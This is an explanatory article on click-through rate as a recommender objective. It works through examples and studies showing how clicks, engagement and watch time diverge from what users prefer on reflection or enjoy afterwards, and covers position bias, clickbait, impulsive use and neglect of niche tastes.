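# Click-through rate as a recommender's objective: collecting clicks versus learning what the user prefers

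## Recommenders, clicks and preferences

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a larger collection to show a person. The items may be news articles, songs, films, products or friends' posts, and usually the person has not asked for anything in particular. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, distinguish recommendation from search in this way because a search engine needs a query, and people cannot type a query for a news event they have not heard of.

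A recommender needs a measure of success to choose items well. A very common one is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system showed the items. Clicks are easy to count, but a person's preferences are much harder to observe. A recommender can collect many clicks without its operators ever learning which item the person would have liked best.

### One cycle of recommendation

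*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a reader who follows the news on a single issue, such as immigration, through an aggregator, a service that gathers articles from many outlets. Every article argues either for or against.

The aggregator's recommender picks a position, for or against, and shows the reader an article that takes it. The reader clicks on the headline or scrolls past. The system logs the response, revises its estimate of how likely this reader is to click on articles of that kind, and uses the new estimate to make its next choice.

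Large platforms add more steps. As Stray and colleagues describe it, the platform first removes items that break its rules, then narrows the rest to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. It scores each candidate for relevance, typically by predicting how the user will respond, and recommends those with the highest scores. Many systems then compare items with one another and reorder them, for instance so that one topic does not fill the page. The basic cycle is the same, since users' responses to these recommendations affect later scores.

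Suppose the aggregator has shown our reader 50 articles and the reader has clicked on 24 of them. Then

CTR = clicks ÷ times shown = 24 ÷ 50 = 48%.

The same fraction can be calculated separately for each position. If 30 of the 50 articles were in favour of immigration and drew 18 clicks, that position has a CTR of 60%. The other 20 drew 6 clicks, a CTR of 30%. If the user is shown one more article in favour and ignores it, the first figure falls to 18 out of 31, or about 58%. After 3,000 such articles, one more ignored article would barely change the CTR.

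Operators have to decide how far back to count clicks when calculating an item's CTR. *Online Components* (Agarwal and Chen, 2010), a tutorial on recommenders that update while they run, compares the options. A CTR from only the latest few minutes fluctuates because few people have seen the item in that time. A CTR over the item's whole life is steady but reacts slowly when interest fades. A moving window over recent periods is a reasonable compromise. The choice matters little where people's interests are stable, which they rarely are in news.

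### Asking people and watching them

A system can learn about its users from explicit feedback, which is a judgement they give when asked, such as a star rating or a survey answer. It can also learn from implicit feedback, which is behaviour it records as they use the system, such as a click or the minutes spent on a video.

*Engagement* is a broader term for recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Stray and colleagues' definition includes only behaviours that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

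According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), explicit feedback takes extra effort from the user but can express dislike as well as liking, while designers typically read implicit feedback as positive only. A click counts in favour of an article, but a missing click is harder to interpret because the reader may have disliked the headline, not noticed it, or been busy with something else.

The boundary is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Some users now click on things deliberately to influence what the system shows them next, so clicks that are supposed to be natural behaviour can be messages to the system. A like counts as engagement but is also close to a stated opinion. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat a like as better evidence than a click that the user values an item, since people also click just to find out what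 something is. They also point to Twitter's "See less often" button as a negative signal that is hard to misread.

A platform can even ask users about an item before they have tried it. The film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Asking is a more direct way to learn what users prefer than recording clicks, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, report that 98.8% of these prompts went unanswered.

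### What a click stands in for

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of the one they want. CTR is a proxy objective whenever the real aim is to show people what they prefer. Using a proxy is not in itself a fault, because most measures of anything people care about are proxies. In *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Jugovac (2019) give the reasoning for using CTR, which is that more clicks indicate more relevant recommendations. They also note that CTR does not show whether readers liked an article once they had opened it.

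For a site that earns money per click, CTR is close to a direct measure of its goal, but it is only a proxy for what the site's readers want. Treating behaviour as the target is well established. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes optimising for clicks, dwell time or likes as still the de facto practice, and according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant ways of evaluating recommenders also treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction.

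It is harder to say what a click is a proxy for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A click on an article shown alone therefore shows only that the reader chose it over nothing. Such clicks reveal a preference between articles only when someone compares the articles' click rates. Even then, people mean at least three things by "what the user truly prefers".

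In one sense, the preferred item is the one the person would pick at this moment. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and this is often sensible. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. That choice is enough to show which flavor the child prefers. If this is the right sense of "prefer", a click is decent evidence, at least when the reader noticed the alternatives.

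Preference can also mean what a person would choose on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, while calm, well informed and making no errors of reasoning. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance* (2024) adapts the idea to recommenders, defining considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Actual choices can fall well short of that. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Judging by the guest's behaviour, the host refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. Nobody can observe reflective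 preferences directly, so designers have to estimate what a user would choose under better conditions, and may substitute their own taste.

The remaining sense of "preference" is satisfaction afterwards. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate the weight an outcome carries in a decision from the pleasure or pain it brings when it happens. They describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so no record of the patient's choices would reveal which toaster is better to use.

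Asking people for a rating afterwards helps, but they may remember the experience differently from how it felt at the time. Their ratings can also reflect things that have little to do with preference. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses the example of a hotel guest whose rating reflects disappointed expectations or the bother of booking, and argues that the decision to stay there may be a more reliable sign of preference.

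The reader of immigration news could easily have a different preference in each sense. They might click on articles in favour of immigration most mornings, think on reflection that the case against it deserves a proper hearing, and find both kinds of article irritating.

Here, the *best recommendation* means the item or position the user truly prefers. Mathematical models generally require a narrower definition, and many define the best item as the one with the highest underlying probability of a click. This makes the problem tractable but assumes away most of the difficulty just described.

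### Collecting clicks and finding the best recommendation

Even if clicks track preference perfectly, collecting as many as possible is a different task from identifying the best item.

Agarwal and Chen (2016), in *Explore-Exploit for Recommender Problems*, use the example of news, where total clicks on recommended articles are an important objective. If the operator knew how likely each article was to be clicked, it could always show the likeliest one, but it can only find this out by showing articles to people. It therefore has to divide a limited number of showings between exploration, which means showing an article to learn about it, and exploitation, which means showing the article that has done best so far.

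A two-item example adapted from the tutorial by Agarwal and Chen illustrates the tension. A site has shown item A a million times and knows that its CTR is very close to 5%. It has shown item B only 100 times and got 4 clicks. If only one visitor remains, the site should show A. If another million are coming, it should test B for longer, because 4 clicks in 100 is consistent with a true rate of 6%, and discovering that rate would bring many more clicks.

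If the site instead only has to name the better item at the end of the trial, further showings of A are nearly worthless, because its rate is already known, and almost every visitor should see B. If B's true rate is 3%, a thousand showings bring about 30 clicks where A would have brought 50. The site loses about 20 clicks but gets a more confident answer. An operator trying to collect clicks would have ended the trial early, once B looked poor. Researchers use a separate measure for each aim. Cumulative regret counts the clicks lost over the whole period by not always showing the best item, and simple regret is the expected loss from the one item named as best when learning ends.

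A system that only exploits can also misjudge what the reader prefers. Suppose the aggregator shows our reader one article on each side, and by chance the reader clicks on the one in favour and skips the one against. The system will show only articles in favour from then on. The reader clicks on half of them, so the CTR looks healthy. Perhaps the reader would have clicked on 70% of the articles against, but the system never shows another one, so its record for that position stays at zero clicks out of one.

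### A reader with a prior belief

The discussion so far has treated the reader's taste as fixed, which may be close enough for songs or ice cream. News on a contested issue is different, because articles can change what the reader thinks, which in turn affects which headlines they click. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts the work of Rossi and colleagues among the first frameworks to model this whole loop, with a single user and a simple recommender.

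Before the first article, their reader already has a belief about immigration, which may come from past experience or from people the reader trusts. Rossi and colleagues call this initial belief the reader's *prejudice*, without implying reproach. It has a lasting influence, because each time an article arrives, the reader's new opinion is a blend of that initial belief, the reader's current opinion and the article's position.

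People differ in how firmly they hold their original belief. After a month of one-sided headlines, someone who has worked with migrants for twenty years may believe roughly what they did before, while someone who had only a vague leaning may move a long way towards the view the aggregator has been showing. Both tend to click on headlines that agree with them, which is known as confirmation bias. But the committed reader's clicks mostly reflect a belief they already held, while the less committed reader's clicks partly reflect the recommendations.

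This complicates the idea of a best recommendation. Suppose the loosely committed reader is mildly against immigration at first and mildly for it after a month of articles in favour. The best position to recommend is "against" if judged by the reader's opinion before the first article, but "for" if judged by their opinion a month later. Both opinions are sincere, so anyone who claims to have found the best recommendation has to say which one they are judging by.

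## Why clicks are used as a training signal

A company can build a recommender without deciding which kind of preference it wants to learn, because it usually has a large record of clicks to train on. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) point out in *BPR* that web servers log every page anyone opens, so almost any site has such a record before it has a recommender. Users add to the record just by using the site.

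Clicks also arrive in large numbers. *Optimization in Online Content Recommendation Services* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses data from Outbrain, a company that supplies the boxes of recommended links at the foot of news articles. On one media site, each two-hour period produced about 2 million boxes of six links and about 100,000 clicks, spread over roughly 500 articles, or around 200 clicks per article. Only one link in 120 drew a click, so any single response revealed little about an article, but the total was enough to compare articles while they were still fresh. Many news articles lose their relevance within hours or days, so a rating that arrives a week later is too late to help decide whether to recommend them.

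A click comes within seconds and can be tied to one item, while other signals are slower or scarcer. In an online shop, a person who buys a recommended product has normally clicked on it first, so purchases are unlikely to outnumber clicks. A streaming service may care most about whether subscribers stay, but a renewal comes once a month and reflects everything the subscriber watched. Jannach and Jugovac note that so few people cancel Netflix that the company finds it hard to trace a change in cancellations to a change in its recommender.

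### From ratings to click logs

Research on recommenders long focused on ratings. The Netflix Prize, the field's best-known contest, rewarded accurate predictions of the star ratings people would give films. According to Jannach and Jugovac, Netflix never used the winning method because it was unclear whether the extra accuracy would justify the engineering work. In 2009, Rendle and colleagues observed that most recent research still assumed explicit feedback, although most of the feedback real systems collected was implicit.

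*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) summarises the argument for using behavioural data, which had taken hold by about 2012. Behavioural data are more plentiful than ratings, and they reflect what people do instead of what they say. They also avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's three stars may be another's four.

Google News was an early example of a recommender judged by clicks. Jannach and Jugovac describe a field test by Das and colleagues, which found that personalised recommendations drew 38% more clicks on average than a list of the most popular stories. On days with big celebrity news, the popular list sometimes did better. Liu and colleagues later added local trends to the system and raised the CTR of the recommendations by around 30% among fairly active users. But the new recommendations took clicks away from other parts of the page, and total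 clicks on the site did not increase. A higher CTR in the recommendation box can therefore mean that readers have found the same stories in a different place.

### From a click log to a ranking

The system first turns its log into training examples. Each time it shows someone an item, it adds a row with a label *y*, which is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if they did not. The row also holds features, which are facts known before any click, such as the item's topic and age or what the person has clicked on before.

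Some systems record only what people chose, and designers then label everything else 0. Rendle and colleagues object that those zeros mix items the person dislikes with items the person has never come across. The unfamiliar items include the ones the system will later have to rank, and a model that fit these labels perfectly would predict 0 for all of them. Logging what appeared on the screen reduces the problem, since the system can then give a 0 only to items the person had a chance to click.

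Next, the designer chooses a model that converts features into a click probability. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *x*, and squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make its predictions agree best with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the logistic loss, which for one row is

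L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Only one of the two terms counts in any row. The loss is −ln p if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. A prediction of 60% gives a loss of 0.51 when a click follows and 0.92 when none does. A prediction of 99% gives a loss of 4.6 when no click follows, so confident mistakes add heavily to the total. A computer adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, until the total loss over all rows stops falling.

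The reader of immigration news shows what this produces. That reader clicked on 18 of 30 articles in favour and 6 of 20 against. Suppose the model's only feature is the article's position, and it predicts the same probability p for every article in favour. The total loss on those 30 rows is −18 ln p − 12 ln(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives 18 ÷ p = 12 ÷ (1 − p), so p = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%. For articles against, the same calculation gives 30%. With one feature, then, the fitted model simply reproduces the two click-through rates. (In terms of scores, an article against gets −0.85 and an article in favour gets 1.25 more, or 0.40.)

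With more features, the model can estimate the click probability of an article nobody has seen yet from how often readers clicked other articles on the same topic or by the same writer. When the reader next opens the aggregator, the system computes a probability for every candidate, sorts the candidates by probability and shows the top few. Large systems replace the weighted sum with a more complex model, such as a neural network, but the labels and the sorting can stay the same.

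Since the system only needs to put items in the right order, it can also learn from pairs of items. Rendle and colleagues assume that a person prefers an item they chose to one they did not, and use the loss −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)))), where xᵢ is the chosen item's score and xⱼ is the other item's. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and is small when the chosen item scores well above the other. In their experiments, models fitted this way ranked items better than the same kinds of model fitted in the standard ways. Both methods assume that people prefer what they choose.

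### Combining several predicted actions

The same method works for any action the system records. If a row gets a 1 whenever the person replied to a post, the model will predict replies.

Large social networks now predict many actions at once. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026), the company's description of how Facebook suggests posts, lists predictions of how long a user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, screenshot it or click the "X" on it. One input for predicting likes is how many likes a creator's posts receive relative to how often people see them, which is a click-through rate for the like button.

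A system with many predictions still has to put the posts in a single order. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including clicks, replies and reports, and gives the formula that combines them:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action).

Welcome actions such as likes have positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, which push a post down.

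The weights make a large difference. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeats figures that a Business Insider reporter took from the code X published in August 2026. Copying a post's link was worth about 20 points, a reply about 5 and a like 0.5. The table applies these weights to two invented posts.

| Action | Weight | Chance for post A | Points for A | Chance for post B | Points for B |
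|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.12 | | 0.22 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although people are less than half as likely to like it. Negative actions can reverse the order again. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, lists the August weight on "not interested" as −43.2. If the model also gave post B a 0.3% chance of that response and post A none, B's total would fall to about 0.09 and A would rank first.

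Such figures go out of date quickly. By December, on Mick's reading, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which analyzes the formula the same network published in 2023, notes that platforms change their weights often.

The company can estimate the probabilities in this formula from a log of behaviour, but it needs more than the log to set the weights. Data on who replied and who copied links do not establish that a copied link should count as much as four replies. The company has to decide that itself or fit the weights to some further outcome, such as whether people come back next month, and either choice is another proxy.

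### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommender relied heavily on click-through rate. Around 2011 and 2012, according to Gamba and colleagues, the company changed its main objective to watch time and the length of viewing sessions.

Ranking by click-through rate (CTR) and ranking by watch time can put the same videos in opposite orders. Suppose 10% of people click on a video with a sensational thumbnail and watch for 20 seconds on average, while 5% click on another video and watch for six minutes. In 1,000 showings, the first video gets 100 clicks and about 33 minutes of viewing, while the second gets 50 clicks and 300 minutes.

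Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change, both in the literature and in YouTube's own statements. One is that it served viewers. CTR rewarded thumbnails and titles that promised more than the video delivered, whereas people who keep watching have presumably found something worth watching. The other is revenue, since longer sessions leave room for more advertisements and YouTube was trying at the time to make advertising profitable at scale.

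Both motives could have been at work, and the change is not evidence for one over the other, because either would have led the company to the same decision. They would lead to different choices only where people watch for a long time and later wish they had not. Gamba and colleagues describe it as still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do, or favours videos that hold attention without being valued later.

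YouTube has also used a measure that lies between the two. Jannach and Jugovac report that its "long CTR" counts a click only if the person then watches a certain fraction of the video. This removes the reward for thumbnails that attract clicks people regret within seconds, and does not favour long videos merely for their length.

### Articles that win a click and end the visit

The Outbrain study by Besbes and colleagues found that CTR has a weakness even for a company that only wants clicks, because an article's CTR excludes any clicks the reader makes after opening it. Each recommended article has its own box of links, so a reader who follows one link may click again. On the sites they examined, between 15% and 30% of clicks on recommendations came after the first one in a visit.

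Besbes and colleagues estimated two quantities for each article. *Clickability* is how likely readers are to click on a link to the article, which depends mainly on the headline. *Engageability* is how likely readers who have arrived at the article are to click on something at the bottom of it. Across about 5,000 estimates, the correlation between the two was only 0.03, so a headline's appeal was almost no help in predicting whether readers would carry on. The researchers call articles with high clickability and low engageability "traffic traps". A system that ranks by CTR will keep recommending these articles because readers keep clicking on them.

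Suppose two articles are each shown 10,000 times. The first gets 100 clicks, and 4% of those readers click again, while the second gets 95 clicks, and 14% click again. The first has the higher CTR, but the second yields more clicks over the two steps, about 108 compared with 104.

Outbrain tested the idea on live traffic by adjusting one class of its algorithms, which supplied about a third of the recommended links, to account for a rough measure of engageability. Clicks per visit from that class rose by 9.86% overall, which was statistically significant, though the gains within smaller subgroups were not always significant.

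This is good evidence that the next click is too narrow a target for a service that aims for several clicks, but weaker evidence about what readers like. Besbes and colleagues plausibly suggest that well-written, interesting articles keep people reading, but an article's engageability would also fall if a reader found exactly what they wanted and closed the page.

### A test of clicks against orders

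The most direct comparison of objectives is *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), in which Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger tested the "similar items" recommender at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer. The recommender shows up to 16 alternatives on a product's page. They trained one model to predict clicks, another to predict additions to the shopping cart and a third to predict orders. All three used the same features and type of model, and each was trained on 3 million product showings drawn from 12 weeks of data.

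The test began on 30 April 2025 and ran for twelve days. Visitors fell into four groups, one for each model and one for a baseline that sorted products by how often shoppers viewed them in the same sessions. Each group saw the recommendation box about 1.8 million times.

The model trained on orders raised gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks. It received slightly fewer clicks than the baseline, a statistically significant drop. The click model did not significantly raise click-through rate, which Weiss and colleagues attribute to the baseline already capturing what shoppers tend to click on.

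The factor of five is an unstable ratio because its denominator, the click model's own effect on merchandise value, was small and not clearly different from zero. There is firmer evidence that the order model beat the click model, with statistically significant differences in cart additions, orders and merchandise value.

The model trained on orders did not, to any great extent, keep showing shoppers products they had already looked at, even though earlier views of a product were among its most important features. The share of clicks that led people to a product they had not seen in the previous 14 days was similar for all the models.

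The paper lists several limits. The test covered one company, whose shops share a similar design, and less than two weeks of one season. Giving each model the same amount of data also removed the main practical advantage of clicks, which is that there are more of them. Earlier tests at the company had shown that extra click data did not improve its click model, but it might help a small shop with few orders.

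Other results are similar. Jannach and Jugovac describe Lee and Hosanagar's study of DVD sales, in which recommendations based on past purchases raised sales by 35% compared with no recommendations. Recommendations based on the pages people had viewed raised sales much less, and the increase was not statistically significant. At eBay, a new ranking method raised CTR by only about 3% but revenue by 6%.

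All of this concerns what the shop wants. An order is stronger evidence of preference than a click because it costs the shopper money, but these figures do not show whether people were happy with what they bought.

### When CTR is a sensible objective

Click-through rate suits a service whose task ends with the click. Besbes and colleagues note that services aiming for a single click per user commonly use it as an objective, often together with the revenue from each click.

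Training on clicks is also reasonable where better signals are missing. Outbrain's service needs no subscription, so it has little data on individual readers, who may never return. A new shop with a few dozen orders a month cannot fit a useful model of orders, and Weiss and colleagues accept that small shops will have to consider how much more click data they have. Such a shop could start with clicks and repeat the comparison once it has sold more, since switching objectives took Digitec Galaxus only a few lines of code. An operator who relies on clicks should count them across the whole page, given what happened at Google News.

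How well a click shows what a user wants depends on how much the user can tell about the item before clicking. People can tell little from a song's title about whether they will enjoy the song. But when a headline is plainly for or against immigration, readers know which side the article takes, so a click is fair evidence that they wanted to read that side at that moment.

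## Where clicks and preferences come apart

Even if no article changes a reader's tastes, clicks can misrepresent them. A reader may not click on an article because they never saw it, or may click on a headline that promises more than the article gives. They may keep clicking on impulse and later wish they had stopped. A system that averages clicks over many people can also neglect the tastes of a few, even if everyone clicks on exactly what they like.

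### Items nobody looked at

Researchers who study clicks often assume that a person clicks on an item only if they look at it and also find it attractive. In terms of probabilities,

probability of a click = probability of looking × probability of finding the item attractive.

Suppose the aggregator puts articles in favour of immigration at the top of the page and articles against it further down, so our reader looks at 90% of the articles in favour and 30% of those against. The reader finds half of the articles in favour attractive and 80% of those against. The click-through rates are then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% for articles in favour and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% for articles against. A system that counts every missing click as a rejection will wrongly infer that the reader prefers articles in favour.

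The mistake also reduces clicks. Articles against would have a CTR of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% in the top position, so the aggregator loses 27 clicks for every 100 articles it shows there. Cumulative regret therefore grows linearly, and more data will not help, because the new clicks only confirm the figures of 45% and 24%.

Qi, Wu and colleagues prove in *Bandit Learning with Implicit Feedback* (2018) that a system can have linear regret if it ignores the chance that the user never looked at an item. They also propose a method that separately estimates the probability that a user looks and the probability that a user who looks will click. For an idealised version of this method, they show that expected regret grows no faster than roughly √(T log T), where T is the number of showings. At that rate, going from 100 showings to 10,000 multiplies regret by about 14, compared with 100 for linear regret,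 and the average regret per showing shrinks towards zero.

A recommendation method that doesn't assume a missing click is a rejection was tested on XuetangX, a Chinese online-course platform that displayed quiz questions in a banner over its lecture videos. Students could click the banner to read the answer. It disappeared after a few seconds, and many students may not have known they could click it, so a missing click was weak evidence that a student wasn't interested in the question. The same question also had different click-through rates at different points in a video. In a replay of four months of logs, the method achieved a click-through rate 8.9% higher than standard methods that make this assumption.

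Clicks alone cannot separate the two probabilities. A CTR of 24% could mean that the reader looks at 30% of the articles and likes 80% of those, or looks at 80% and likes 30% of those. Qi and colleagues had to decide for themselves which features of a banner affect whether students notice it and which affect whether they want it. Varying the positions at random also helps, and XuetangX did this when it collected the data. If our aggregator swapped its two positions half the time, the reader would look at 60% of the articles on each side. The click-through rates would then be 30% for articles in favour and 48% for articles against, which matches the order of the reader's preferences.

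### Headlines that promise too much

Even someone who looks at a headline judges only the headline when deciding whether to click. Suppose one headline about a secret deal on migrants draws clicks from 12% of the people who see it, but only a fifth of them are glad they read the article. A plainer headline on another article draws clicks from 6%, and four-fifths of those readers are glad. Ranking by CTR puts the first article on top, even though over 1,000 showings of each, it pleases 24 people and disappoints 96, while the second pleases 48 and disappoints 12.

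Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, use the word *tolerance* for cases where curiosity draws a person into an item and they carry on even after realising that they don't want it. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. In logs from shopping and short-video services, users with more signs of tolerance, such as clicking without buying or watching only briefly, tended to be less active. This is only a correlation, and people who are losing interest in a service for other reasons might also show these signs.

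A live test on a video platform with millions of users is better evidence. Zou and colleagues relabeled these clicks in the training data so that they no longer counted as full signs of interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The signals are rough, however, because someone who clicks on a coat and doesn't buy it may have enjoyed looking.

A platform can also try to recognise clickbait before anyone clicks. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified example of the weighted ranking formulas that social networks use. The formula adds 10 times the probability that the user will share a post and subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait. The clickbait term is a judgment about the post, not a prediction of the user's behaviour, so someone has to decide what counts as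 clickbait.

### Impulse and considered choice

A person can also click on something that is exactly what the headline promised and still wish they had stopped earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues model this mathematically by giving each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The model treats System 2's preferences as the user's real ones. In the model, the platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

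The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

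A session has two phases. The first lasts until System 2 has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The user then stays for as long as System 1 wants one more item. This second phase lasts p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because System 2 gains nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

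expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows some cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
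| More moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the session from 5 items to 10, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes it entirely. The platform can't distinguish them by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. Sessions get longer as the platform moves towards that point, and if it goes any further, the user quits altogether.

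Moreish content is often also more enjoyable, and in that case engagement can be a good guide up to a point. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p, so value rises with moreishness. The net benefit is highest at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 6 items and is worth 6. Session length is highest at p ≈ 0.9, where the user sees between 13 and 14 items and gains nothing. A platform that started at p = 0 and kept increasing engagement would help its users at first and then harm them.

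This result shows that the problem can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay could keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off, so its real value to them may be negative. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect the problem to be common. Impulsive reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will mostly learn about impulses.

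### The majority's taste

A click does not show how much a person likes something, so clicks can lead a recommender to the wrong items even if people look at everything, headlines are honest and nobody acts on impulse.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a recommender that shows a user two items at a time, over many rounds. In each round, the user picks one or neither. Items are either popular or niche. All users get the same positive average value, V, from popular items. A small fraction f of users love niche items and value them at (1 − f) ÷ f, while everyone else values them at −1. The average value of a niche item over all users is therefore zero, the same as picking nothing. Each item's value also has a random part, so users sometimes pick an item they usually like less.

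With values V₁ and V₂ for the two items, standard results for this kind of choice give

probability of picking an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) ÷ (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

expected value to the user = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂).

Suppose V = 1 and 1 user in 100 values niche items at 99. If the system shows two popular items, each user has an 84.5% chance of picking one. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, the chance of a pick falls to 75.5% for the 99 users who dislike niche items and rises to almost 100% for the one who loves them. The system then gets about 9 fewer picks per 100 users in a single round. But the enthusiast's expected value rises from about 1.9 to about 99, which outweighs the other users' combined loss. Click-through rate doesn't reflect this gain because it counts the enthusiast's pick once, however much the item is worth to them.

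Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar prove that when f is small enough, a system should never show a niche item if its goal is to get as many picks as possible. They compare this policy with one that starts by showing one item of each type, updates its estimate of the chance that the user loves niche items, and switches to popular items only if the estimate drops below its starting value. When f is very small, a single round in which the user doesn't pick the niche item is enough to trigger the switch, so most users who dislike niche items see only one.

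The gains and losses depend on how much weight the platform gives to later rounds, given by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0, only the current round counts. The table compares the mixed policy with showing only popular items, for V = 1 and a very small f.

| Discount factor δ | Change in picks | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
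| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As δ approaches 1, the loss of picks disappears, because the test is short and the platform has a long time to make up for it, but the gain in value remains. By the main bound, this gain is at least 1 ÷ (V + 1) whenever V is at least 1/3, or 50% in the example. In simulations, a simpler policy that needed none of these values in advance also gave users much more value with little loss of picks, as long as the benefits of niche items were concentrated on few enough people.

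The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that rarer tastes are stronger. If 1 user in 1,000 loves niche items, the model assumes that user values them at 999. If the enthusiasts in the example valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the long-run gain would be only about 4%. The conflict between picks and value also requires enthusiasts to be so rare that the early test can't recover the picks it loses within the platform's time horizon. With 1 enthusiast in 100, the formulas imply that the test recovers them after roughly 60 rounds. A platform that expects its users to stay that long should try niche items even if it cares only about engagement.

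### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared an engagement ranking with users' own judgments. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter and answered questions about its tone and politics.

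Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet, so the study tests engagement in general, not only clicks. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the latest ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the extra time came with almost no increase in how much people said they wanted the tweets.

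The political tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all the tweets it chose, participants saw more hostility towards the other political side, and reading those tweets left them with a worse opinion of that side.

Each person had rated roughly twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten that the person most wanted to see. These timelines were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility was in tweets attacking the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timelines. People therefore say they want some of the divisiveness in their feeds.

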